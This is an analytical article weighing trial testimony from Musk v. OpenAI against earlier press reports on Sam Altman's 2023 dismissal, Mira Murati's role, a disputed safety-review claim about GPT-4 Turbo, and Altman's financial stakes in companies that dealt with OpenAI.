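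Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told jurors that safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission and that a nonprofit's board cannot accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume its version of the facts, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman misled anyone. But his argument does show how directors with no objection to selling products could still regard a lack of candour as a threat to safety.

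Other evidence suggests that at least some directors cared more about caution than about OpenAI's survival. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that the company would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that letting this happen would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever also testified that, within days of the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, and remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. In the deposition, Eddy asked him about links between Toner, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's founders, apparently to suggest that the directors favoured a rival. But the merger talks came after the vote and, by Sutskever's account, were extremely brief, so they are better evidence of what the directors would accept in an emergency than of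 why they removed Altman.

The early explanation is wrong only in its strict form, that the board dismissed Altman for wanting to sell AI too quickly. The tension Hao and Warzel described between caution and commerce was real. Campbell testified that she had watched OpenAI turn from research towards products, and the directors had to rely on Altman to tell them how that was going. Their distrust of him mattered more because OpenAI's technology could cause harm.

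Sutskever seems to have become less hopeful about finding a better person for the job. He said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at power, and that the choice will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get that position.

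## What did the trial show about Mira Murati's part in the removal?

Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati. Yet she signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return three days after his dismissal. Reporters had pointed out this puzzle two years before the trial, and Murati had replied publicly. She worded her reply carefully, so testing it requires a close look at what she denied.

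### The 2024 report and Murati's reply

On 7 March 2024 The New York Times reported that Murati had played a "pivotal role" in Altman's dismissal (the blogger thezvi reprinted the main passages). Mike Isaac of the Times wrote on X that she had "approached the board with concerns about Sam Altman's leadership" in the weeks before it, and also reported her reply (Isaac, 2024). Unnamed people told the Times that Murati went to some of the directors in October 2023 and described how Altman got his way. She said he would first tell people what they wanted to hear, and if they resisted or took too long to decide, he would try to undermine their credibility. She told the directors that she had already sent Altman a private memo about some of this, and shared parts of it with them. Sutskever brought them similar complaints at about the same time. Some directors feared that Murati and Sutskever would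 both quit if nothing changed.

Murati answered that night in a message to OpenAI's staff, which she made public the next day. "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam," she wrote. She said she had given feedback when individual board members contacted her directly, and that it was "all feedback Sam already knew". She denied that this made her responsible for the old board's actions or meant she had supported them. She said she still found those actions "perplexing" and had fought them "aggressively". In her public post, she accused the former directors of trying to scapegoat her with "anonymous and misleading claims".

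Murati denied starting the conversations with directors, but she did not deny taking part in them. Several outlets missed this. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) reported her reply as a much broader denial. When she left the company that September, Fortune (2024) wrote that she had denied complaining to the board. Another Fortune article published the same day, *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), stated as fact that she had played a role in ousting Altman. The Ben's Bites newsletter *CTO's feedback and ousted CEO* was more accurate, noting that her message confirmed parts of the story but rejected any suggestion that she wanted Altman out. Thezvi thought the report and the reply could both be true, though he allowed that either side might be lying.

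Both the former directors and Murati had reasons to slant their accounts. Thezvi suspected that at least one former director had talked to the Times, and the directors had taken months of criticism for not explaining themselves. Murati still worked for Altman, who publicly thanked her the same week for "our strong partnership and her leadership during the drama".

Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman agreed with the Times and went further. In a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), Hagey wrote that Murati had given the directors "some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's management failings", and that the directors felt unable to say so. They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a new chief executive, but she led a revolt against them instead. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an online summary of the affair, Murati and other executives gave the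 directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executives would quit.

### What Murati gave Altman and what she gave Sutskever

The private memo exists and became public through the trial. Murati dated it 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. According to Seetharaman, Murati called it "Feedback from Mira to Sam (only Sam had access to this)".

Her main complaint was that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" produced "chaos and churn". She wrote that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because its leaders kept changing priorities and moving people between projects. Field quotes more of the memo, in which Murati told Altman that he often said things that seemed to conflict. She had heard him say that the company was too slow or that some person or team was failing, but also that he didn't know what was going on and might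 be wrong. She also objected to learning of his concerns from other people. She complained that people at OpenAI talked most about reaching $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how they did it.

She proposed that Altman "get informed", raise changes through official channels and, when unsure, "go directly to Mira". These read like requests from a senior manager who wants her boss to stop going around her. In the published passages, she does not accuse Altman of lying or hint that he should leave. The passages are also milder than what the Times's sources said she told the directors a year later, which was that he manipulated people.

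Murati's opinion of Altman does seem to have worsened by then. In the deposition that jurors watched, a lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. Murati paused for a long time and said, "Not always." According to Bensinger and Babu (2026), she said he had at times deceived her and others, and agreed that he had set executives against each other and undermined her as technology chief.

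The material Murati passed to Sutskever is harder to fit with her 2024 reply. Besides the screenshots, it included the secondhand story about Altman's exit from Y Combinator. That was gossip about an earlier job, and there is no sign that she had raised it with Altman as feedback. Sutskever was also a member of the board, though she may have thought of him simply as a colleague. She may also have been responding to a request from him, without knowing what he would do with the material.

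### The texts of 19 and 20 November 2023

The board's announcement of Altman's departure (OpenAI, 2023) praised Murati's "critical role in OpenAI's evolution into a global AI leader". The directors clearly expected her to reassure people. By the end of the weekend Murati, as interim chief executive, had rehired Altman. He asked her by text whether D'Angelo knew about the rehiring, and she said yes.

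That text was one of 78 that the two exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman was waiting for news of the directors' decision and asked, "directionally good or bad?" Murati replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." In other texts, she told him that the board wanted a new chief executive that night, whom she called "rando twitch guy", and that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". When Altman offered to walk away if that would help, she answered that the directors were convinced he had to go and had "walked me through all the reasons".

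Murati was also texting Satya Nadella, who didn't answer most of her messages. In one she said she was not putting her name on something, apparently the board's Sunday statement defending the dismissal. On Monday morning she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked, "For real this time?", and Murati said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella to publicly support the whole team so OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk.

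The petition was the staff letter, and Murati's signature came first. The signers accused the board of failing to provide evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and complained that it had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". The first complaint was odd coming from Murati, since she had supplied some of the directors' evidence and they had just told her their reasons. She could fairly have meant that they had given the staff no evidence, but few of the other signers can have known how much she had told the board.

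Murati very likely wanted Altman back. Rehiring him and signing the letter were public acts, or close to it, and they put her in open conflict with the board. Her messages to Altman and his allies are less reliable evidence, because she had good reason to sound loyal to a man who might soon be her boss again.

### Toner's criticism and Murati's explanation

In her video testimony, Toner called the directors' conversations with Murati "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam", and said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about them. Toner said Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that she was the person who could legitimize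 it.

Toner's remark about the wind does not fit the texts well. Murati rehired Altman, lobbied Microsoft and signed first, so she was not waiting to see who would win. Toner may have been describing the first day or two, or may have meant that Murati was passive about helping the board. Toner also had a motive to spread the blame. The directors' plan depended on Murati's cooperation, and if Hagey is right that they felt they had to keep her role secret, they could hardly expect the staff to learn of it unless Murati told them.

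Murati said her concerns were "completely management related". She had been "asking Sam to lead, and lead with clarity", and not to get in the way of her very hard job. She testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller account of why they removed him, which fits Hagey's description of the executives' ultimatum. After his removal, she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

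"Completely" is too strong, because Murati said in the same deposition that Altman had misled her about a safety review, and a false statement about safety is more than a matter of management style. It is easier to believe that she feared for the company, since even Sutskever gave the same reason for signing the letter.

### Was it inconsistent to criticise Altman and want him back?

The subtitle of Field's article in The Verge says that Murati had "receipts" but that they "mostly confuse her own story". Field compares the memo and the help Murati gave Sutskever with her texts to Altman, and writes that she seemed to switch sides almost immediately.

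That reading assumes Murati wanted Altman dismissed, but none of the testimony or documents reported from the trial shows her asking for that. Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman, whereas Murati, in her memo, asked Altman to come to her first. People can complain about a boss, even bitterly, without wanting the board to fire him with no successor ready, so her complaints are compatible with her support for his return. Her position changed less than Sutskever's did.

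Murati's wish to keep Altman as chief executive is harder to explain, since she testified that he was not always honest with her. The risk of collapse was a good reason to want him back that week, but a weaker reason to have wanted him there in the first place, unless she thought his faults could be corrected or that any replacement would be worse. In her reported testimony, she didn't say which she believed.

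Field's account of what Murati told other people is better supported. Thezvi recalled that everyone at the time saw Murati as a reluctant caretaker who was as surprised as anyone by the dismissal, and argued in 2024 that if this was false, it was important for someone to have said so. The trial showed that this view of her was at least misleading. Murati may not have expected the vote, but she knew a good deal about the complaints behind it.

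### Verdicts on the report and the reply

The record supports the Times's report on its main points. The memo is the best evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's memory and because the Times's sources described it correctly about two years before the public could read it. Toner's testimony confirms that Murati's concerns strongly influenced the board. Toner could have been one of the Times's unnamed sources, so her testimony may only repeat under oath what she had already told the paper. But Murati, who had no wish to help the Times, had already conceded in her reply that she gave directors feedback. "Pivotal" is a fair word for her part, since she supplied so much of the evidence, provided that readers don't take it to mean she sought Altman's removal.

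Murati's denial that she "approached" the directors remains untested. Toner spoke about how much the conversations mattered but not about who began them. The denial could be true, since Sutskever had chosen to confide in Toner and the directors could then have gone to Murati to check what he said. In March 2024 a lawyer for Sutskever also denied that Sutskever had approached the board, according to a comment by the writer Gwern that thezvi reprinted. Given what Sutskever later said about his memo, such a denial can be accurate and still give the public very little information.

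The evidence supports only part of the rest of Murati's reply. The texts and the letter support her statement that she fought the board's actions, and add much detail. The memo supports her claim that Altman already knew her criticisms, but only for the criticisms it contains. Toner contradicts her on responsibility if Murati meant that her feedback had little to do with the decision, but not if she meant only that the directors made it. Her word "perplexing" is hard to reconcile with her text that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, although she could have understood those reasons and still found the decision baffling. She was wrong to call the Times's account "misleading", since its main claims have held up. She also did not mention the screenshots she had given to Sutskever.

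## Did Altman misstate whether a new model needed a safety review?

Some of the screenshots Murati gave Sutskever concerned an exchange in which, by her account, Altman falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model could skip a safety review. The Wall Street Journal published the allegation more than a year before jurors heard it from Murati, so it is the clearest case of a press report about Altman that a witness later repeated under oath.

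### What the deployment safety board did

The deployment safety board was a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft, separate from the board of directors that dismissed Altman. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up the review process in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in other products. Staff then documented in detail the model's risks and what they had done to measure and reduce them. This included adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

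OpenAI (2023), writing for the same summit, said that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models "above a certain capability threshold". The board had no say over which models the companies trained.

No law required these reviews, so they depended on executives sending models to the board. Skipping a review would not have made a model dangerous, but OpenAI was telling governments about the board as evidence of its caution, and outsiders would probably not have known if a model had skipped review. A chief executive who could exempt a model by citing a lawyer's opinion could easily have avoided the board.

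The threshold also left room for honest disagreement. In its statement of 26 October 2023, OpenAI described GPT-4 as the first model eligible for review but did not say where the threshold lay. Eleven days later the company announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor that could take in much longer texts. One person could reasonably have thought that the review of GPT-4 covered the new model, and another that it needed its own.

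*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes two other complaints the directors had involving the same committee. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These complaints differ from the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, which is about what Altman told Murati.

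### From Sutskever's memo to The New Yorker

The earliest known version is in Sutskever's 2023 memo, in a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". There, Sutskever accuses Altman of lying about the opinion of Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. DSB stands for the deployment safety board.

Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article appears to be the first published account. According to thezvi's summary of it, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not have to go through the joint safety board, but the head lawyer denied saying so. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which described the same article, said that Altman's statement appeared in a screenshot from Murati's Slack channel and that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations". That wording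 could suggest that the lawyer had defended Altman. Thezvi's account of the lawyer's response makes more sense and matches what Murati later told the court.

Hagey therefore had the main facts, including the model's name, a year before The New Yorker published them and before she could have copied them from the court files.

Farrow and Marantz treated the episode cautiously in April 2026. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, they wrote that Altman purportedly "dissembles about safety requirements". They listed this with complaints such as his offering the same job to two people, and said that each example alone might be "greeted with a shrug". Farrow was less exact on the radio, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, where he mentioned allegations that Altman had deceived board members and executives about "the safety testing requirements of some product". This seems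 to combine Murati's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo with Toner's about GPT-4.

The dates also conflict. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, the magazine reported that Murati sent memos to Altman and the board soon after the exchange about the review. The memo released at the trial cannot be one of them, because she wrote it when even GPT-4 was months from release. Either she wrote something else in 2023, or someone compressed the story in retelling it.

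### What Murati told the court

In a video deposition shown to jurors on 6 May 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No." *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest account of this testimony.

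She said she checked with Kwon after speaking to Altman, and that the two men's statements "were not the same thing", which she called a "misalignment". To be safe, she said, she made sure the model went through the board.

Peters did not name the model, but Big Technology identified it as GPT-4 Turbo in its summary of her testimony. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy had also used that name when she questioned Sutskever about the same section of his memo, so the identification is probably correct.

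Murati's evidence that the review went ahead is the most useful addition to the earlier accounts. Thezvi, writing about Hagey's article in 2025, had assumed that OpenAI decided to skip the review. He thought that decision "not crazy" and objected only to the lie about the lawyer. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place. Microsoft's 2023 statement mentions reviews of "several frontier models, including GPT-4" without listing the others, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Murati. A dated approval from the committee would be better evidence than her memory, but she was the chief technology officer and says she arranged the review herself.

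Some headlines and summaries overstated the allegation. Peters wrote that Altman had lied about the "safety standards" for a model, but the alleged falsehood concerned what lawyers had decided about a procedure. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, wrote of lawyers allowing OpenAI to "leapfrog over certain safety protocols". She was describing what Altman had allegedly claimed, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had released the model unchecked. It did not, according to Murati, because she didn't rely on Altman's claim.

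### One source or several?

Before the trial, the public knew of the allegation from unnamed people and descriptions of private documents. Murati made it in her own name and under oath, and she had first-hand knowledge of the exchange.

She was probably the source of the earlier versions as well. All the screenshots in this part of Sutskever's memo were hers, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Thezvi guessed in 2025 that she was a source for Hagey's article too, based on its content and timing, though he said he had no inside knowledge.

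By the time of the trial, Murati was running a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she stood to gain if Altman looked bad. But criticising him may also have been risky for her. The New Yorker reported that after she left OpenAI, Altman's ally Josh Kushner called her and said he was "concerned about" her "reputation", in what seemed to be a veiled threat. Kushner's representative said this account lacked context, and Altman said he was unaware of the call. Her testimony was fairly restrained for someone trying to damage a competitor, since she volunteered that the model had gone through review.

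### What Altman, Kwon and OpenAI answered

Altman testified six days after jurors watched Murati's deposition. His reported answers to Molo's questions about his honesty were general. The Mendocino Voice reported that he paused when asked whether he was completely trustworthy, then said, "I think so." He also said that he typically told the truth but had told the occasional lie, according to the Daily Journal. When Molo put it to him that people had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that."

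In these answers, Altman neither admitted nor denied what Murati described. Most people, if asked under oath, would have to admit that they have sometimes lied, so his admission is little evidence of what happened with GPT-4 Turbo. His statement that he is honest in business doesn't explain where he got the idea that the lawyers had cleared the model.

Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, could explain much of this. His only reported reply is the denial in Hagey's article, and neither thezvi nor Windows Central says whether he gave it to the newspaper in 2025 or to Murati in 2023. The Journal had a second person contradicting Altman only if Kwon spoke to the newspaper, because a denial taken from Murati's screenshots would be part of the same evidence as everything else. Kwon was not among the witnesses Big Technology listed after two weeks of the trial.

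Eddy asked Sutskever whether he knew if Kwon had in fact been "disturbed" by discussions with Altman, as the memo apparently said. Sutskever answered that he had got this from Murati and believed it. Eddy also asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board and whether Altman had supported or opposed that. Her questions suggest OpenAI's defence was that the review took place and Altman had not tried to prevent it. Even if both points are true, Altman could still have misreported the lawyers' opinion.

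### A lie or a misunderstanding

Altman lied only if he knew that the lawyers had not said what he told Murati they had said. Murati could testify to what Altman and Kwon each told her, but her reported testimony does not cover what Kwon had told Altman.

The discrepancy could have several innocent explanations. Kwon might have said a review was arguably unnecessary, and Altman might have understood him to mean it was definitely unnecessary. The two men might have been answering different questions about an unclear threshold for review. Or Altman might have asked a different lawyer. Sutskever's memo refers to "Jason's opinion", but in Murati's testimony, as Peters reports it, Altman cited the legal department. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon was general counsel at the time, Sutskever did not remember Kwon's title. If someone else was running the department by then, Altman's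 statement about it could have been accurate even though Kwon disagreed. That explanation fails if Altman named Kwon. The screenshot Windows Central describes could show whether he did, if it contains Altman's own words.

Murati's word "misalignment" fits a misunderstanding, but it may just be an executive's polite term for something worse. Her "No" was blunter, but the lawyer had asked whether the statement was true as she understood it, and a person can say something untrue without lying. In the answers Peters quotes, she does not use the word "lie", which came from Sutskever's memo and from reporters.

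Other evidence makes an innocent mistake less likely. The alleged error would have conveniently removed a step before a release. Toner's complaint about the GPT-4 enhancements involved an error in the same direction, and two such errors are harder to explain as misunderstandings than one, though Toner is not a neutral witness because she had voted to dismiss Altman. The alleged error also fits Murati's wider complaint that Altman told different people opposite things, which she said he kept doing after his return, according to Forbes, as cited by Gizmodo.

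That habit need not involve a plan to avoid safety reviews. Farrow told WNYC that Altman tends to tell different groups possibly conflicting things that make each feel he shares its concerns, and that Altman had spoken to him about being a people pleaser. Such a person might tell a technology chief that the lawyers were not concerned about a review without thinking hard about whether that was true. A deliberate lie would also have been easy to expose, because Murati could ask Kwon, and she did.

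The trial record supports the Journal's report that Kwon contradicted what Altman told Murati about the legal advice, though the record and the report probably rely on the same source. The record contradicts any claim that GPT-4 Turbo escaped review. On the reported evidence, Altman probably told Murati something untrue, but whether he knew it was untrue remains untested without an account from Kwon or Altman of what they said to each other.

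## What did the trial add to reports about Altman's financial interests?

Some of the directors who dismissed Altman also complained that they knew too little about his financial interests. Before the trial, reporters had followed up two parts of this complaint: his legal ownership of a fund that carried OpenAI's name, and his personal stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI. The trial record adds little about the fund but a great deal about his stakes in those companies.

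### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with money from Microsoft and other outside investors. In February 2024, Axios reported that Altman, not OpenAI, legally owned the fund. OpenAI replied that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Within weeks, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showed that Altman had transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who helped run the fund.

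Owning a fund on paper can matter even without a share of the profits. Altman still controlled OpenAI's venture fund when the board dismissed him in November 2023, so he might have left the company and kept control of the fund. In her May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said he had never told the directors that he owned it, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

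The trial mostly repeated this complaint. Field's account for The Verge lists the fund among the alleged omissions behind the dismissal. Altman answered in general terms, saying that his conflicts were fully disclosed, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI had conceded the ownership two years earlier, so that part of the 2024 reporting is supported. Whether the directors knew is still their word against his, though an old board paper or email mentioning the ownership could settle it. No reported testimony connects the ownership with any particular investment, so its effect on the fund's decisions is untested.

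### Nine companies that dealt with OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal examined Altman's other investments in June 2024. Quartz, summarising the article, reported that he had invested in hundreds of startups and that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion. He was an early investor in Reddit, Airbnb and Stripe. His salary at OpenAI was about $65,000.

The Wall Street Journal returned to the subject in April 2026, shortly before the trial. *Sam Altman’s Side Hustles Blur the Line* noted that Altman had never received direct equity in OpenAI, and recalled his telling a Senate hearing in 2023, "I'm doing this because I love it." At trial, Molo challenged another part of that testimony, Altman's statement that he had no equity in OpenAI. The statement was accurate only for direct equity, because Altman had an indirect interest through another company in which he had invested, which he did not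 mention to the senators.

On 12 May Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and the value of Altman's holdings in them at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) and GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, together give the details for the five that drew the most attention.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake, 31 December 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
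|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | About $1.7 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 on future electricity |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | A deal, terms not reported |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Online forums | None; already sold | $200 million data deal in May 2024 |

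The other four were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, an AI device maker; Software Applications, an AI company; and Formation Bio, which develops drugs.

The three largest stakes add up to about $2.6 billion, and Helion makes up about two-thirds of that. The Helion figure is an estimate based on Altman's confirmation that he owns roughly a third of the company and on an earlier $5.4 billion valuation by private investors. Helion has no revenue and no working power plant. The total can't be compared directly with the Journal's 2024 figure of $2.8 billion, which covered all his holdings, including those in companies with no link to OpenAI.

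The size of a company's deal with OpenAI is a poor guide to how much Altman stood to gain. Cerebras had by far the largest reported contract, but his stake in it was very small by his standards. OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, the company where he had the most at stake. Reddit's absence from his holdings at the end of 2025 is also a little misleading, because his shares were worth more than $600 million when it went public in 2024, the year it made its deal with OpenAI.

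The trial record supports the Journal's reporting that the interests existed. It also adds values for individual companies, which Altman did not dispute in the reported testimony.

Brockman held stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to trial disclosures cited in a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026). Brockman chaired OpenAI's board until it removed Altman in 2023, so at least one of the people supposed to supervise Altman had a financial reason to want Altman's investments to do well.

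### What the directors knew

The Journal reported that some of the directors who fired Altman felt they could not understand how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI unless he properly disclosed his startup holdings. Testimony from Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023, complicates this. She recalled a proposal for OpenAI to sign a large energy supply agreement with Helion, a company in which both Altman and Brockman had an interest. According to the regional news service Bay City News, she said they had disclosed those interests to the board and had not voted on the deal.

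Zilis is a believable witness on this point because her testimony helps Altman, even though she has four children with Musk and was otherwise critical of the proposal. She called it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. She testified that this kind of incident made her worry about Altman's candour, although she also said the board had known about his interest.

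Her testimony contradicts the directors' complaint if they meant that Altman told them nothing about his outside interests. But a board can know about one large holding without knowing what else its chief executive owns. No one has tested whether the old directors ever had a full list of his interests.

The new board probably knew more about Altman's conflicts of interest than the old one had. Taylor, its chairman, testified that Altman had been forthright about them and had sent a note detailing them before the board updated its conflict-of-interest policy, Seetharaman reported. A written list is much better evidence than a general assurance, but this one doesn't show what Toner and McCauley had received. Altman also had good reason to be thorough with the new board, because the old one had dismissed him over his candour.

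Directors also cannot learn from a list of holdings what Altman will propose next. Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the Journal's April article, says he asked OpenAI to lead an investment of about $500 million in Helion and sought its involvement with Stoke Space, a rocket company in which his family office has a stake. Some employees and board members were "unaware of or uncomfortable with" the proposals, but only their being unaware would count against Taylor's testimony. Molo's exhibit is no evidence on this point, because it covered companies that had already done business with OpenAI, and Stoke was not among them.

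The Reddit deal is a better test of disclosure because OpenAI commented on it publicly. In its May 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and that the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO and approved by its independent Board of Directors". Readers would assume from this that Altman had not taken part in the deal.

Altman helped negotiate the deal. He testified that it grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. Molo said he had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading the negotiations. Altman answered that other people had been in the room, that the board was to approve any final terms, and that this was "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". If his explanation is true, the directors knew what he was doing. But OpenAI had told the public about his shares without mentioning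 his part in the talks, which came out at the trial.

### Did the stakes affect OpenAI's decisions?

Altman said he generally recused himself where his interests might conflict with OpenAI's. When Molo asked what this meant for Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out much of what a chief executive does before a deal reaches the board.

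Altman first invested in Helion, an energy company, in 2015, became its chairman that year, and invested another $375 million in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He said he was "recused" from the 2024 agreement "on both sides", and he did not sign it. He knew of the second agreement, in March 2026, but said he was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, as the companies explored a larger deal. Until then, he had chaired Helion while spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power.

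Altman therefore helped put Helion on OpenAI's agenda. Stepping aside for the vote does not remove that influence, since the staff who assess the deal still work for him. The House committee's letter quotes the Journal's report that some employees were "unnerved" by the $500 million proposal. They avoided a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

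The proposed investment would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation. OpenAI turned it down, which is some evidence that Altman could not simply direct OpenAI's money into his own companies. OpenAI did agree to a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion has used that deal to attract other investors. Such a deal can raise the value of Altman's stake before OpenAI pays for any power.

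Altman's stake in Helion seems to have grown in value. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Thrive Capital, the investment firm run by Altman's ally Josh Kushner, invested in Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. That would make Altman's share worth at least $4.1 billion. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, so its valuation of Helion is not fully independent.

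There is a reasonable case that a deal with Helion could benefit OpenAI as well as Altman. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Altman had backed fusion for years before ChatGPT created much of that need. Microsoft, which has no such personal stake, has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board so that the companies could explore partnerships.

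Showing that Altman's stakes changed a decision would require a comparison of Helion's terms with those of other suppliers, or evidence that OpenAI would have refused the deal without his support. The reported testimony includes neither. Zilis's impression that the proposal was an outlier comes closest, but she was judging the technology as well as the conflict. The record supports the claim that Altman promoted a company he partly owned, but whether this led OpenAI to make a worse decision is untested. The same is true of Reddit, where he helped negotiate a deal but the board had the final say.

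### Inquiries and the share offering

The House committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial. Its Republican chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing and all documents since 2015 about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and its audit committee, which the new board had created to review such conflicts. He set a deadline of 22 May. The committee wanted to know whether executives were using charitable money to inflate the value of companies in which they held stakes.

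Comer's letter is evidence of official concern, but it does not corroborate the press reports, because it relies on them. It also overstates the Journal's report. Comer wrote that the board had asked Altman to step down "due to" how little it knew about his investments, but the Journal said that potential conflicts contributed to his removal. Toner testified that there was no single cause.

Four days later, on the day Molo cross-examined Altman, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They were worried about public pensions, which they said would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares through pooled funds once the company went public. The letter asked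 the SEC to apply especially strict scrutiny to OpenAI's filings, although the headline of Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) suggests that it requested an investigation of the offering. The SEC declined to comment.

A separate group of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena in June. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which include advertising, health data, minors and chatbots' tendency to flatter users. The list does not mention Altman's investments, but it does include "company policies", which might cover OpenAI's rules on conflicts of interest.

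CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI has also filed confidentially for an initial public offering, which lets the SEC review the company's draft before investors see it. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio and of OpenAI's related-party transactions, meaning its dealings with its own investors, executives and their companies.

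The $665 billion in that title is OpenAI's commitments to buy chips, energy and data-centre capacity, according to Wallstreetcn, which relays a report by The Information on the confidential document. That sum has little to do with Altman's stakes. The Wallstreetcn article also says that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, but its main example is Microsoft, an investor and supplier. Its claim that OpenAI had become Altman's private cash machine does not follow from those figures.

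Molo's exhibit gave the value of Altman's stakes, but for most of the nine companies the public still does not know how much money passed between them and OpenAI. A public prospectus would be more useful for checking Altman's conflicts, because US rules generally require companies to describe transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, including the sums involved.

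## Which earlier reports did the trial contradict or leave untested?

The directors' reported testimony does not include the most dramatic explanation for Altman's removal. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The story connected the letter with Q*, a model that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the letter and called it one of several factors in the dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted another unnamed person who said the board never received one.

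The Verge's live blog of the trial (Lopatto et al., 2026) gives the reasons for Altman's dismissal that came up in Toner's deposition, and Q* is not among them. According to Fortune, she said the dismissal had no single cause, so a smaller worry that nobody raised in court may also have contributed.

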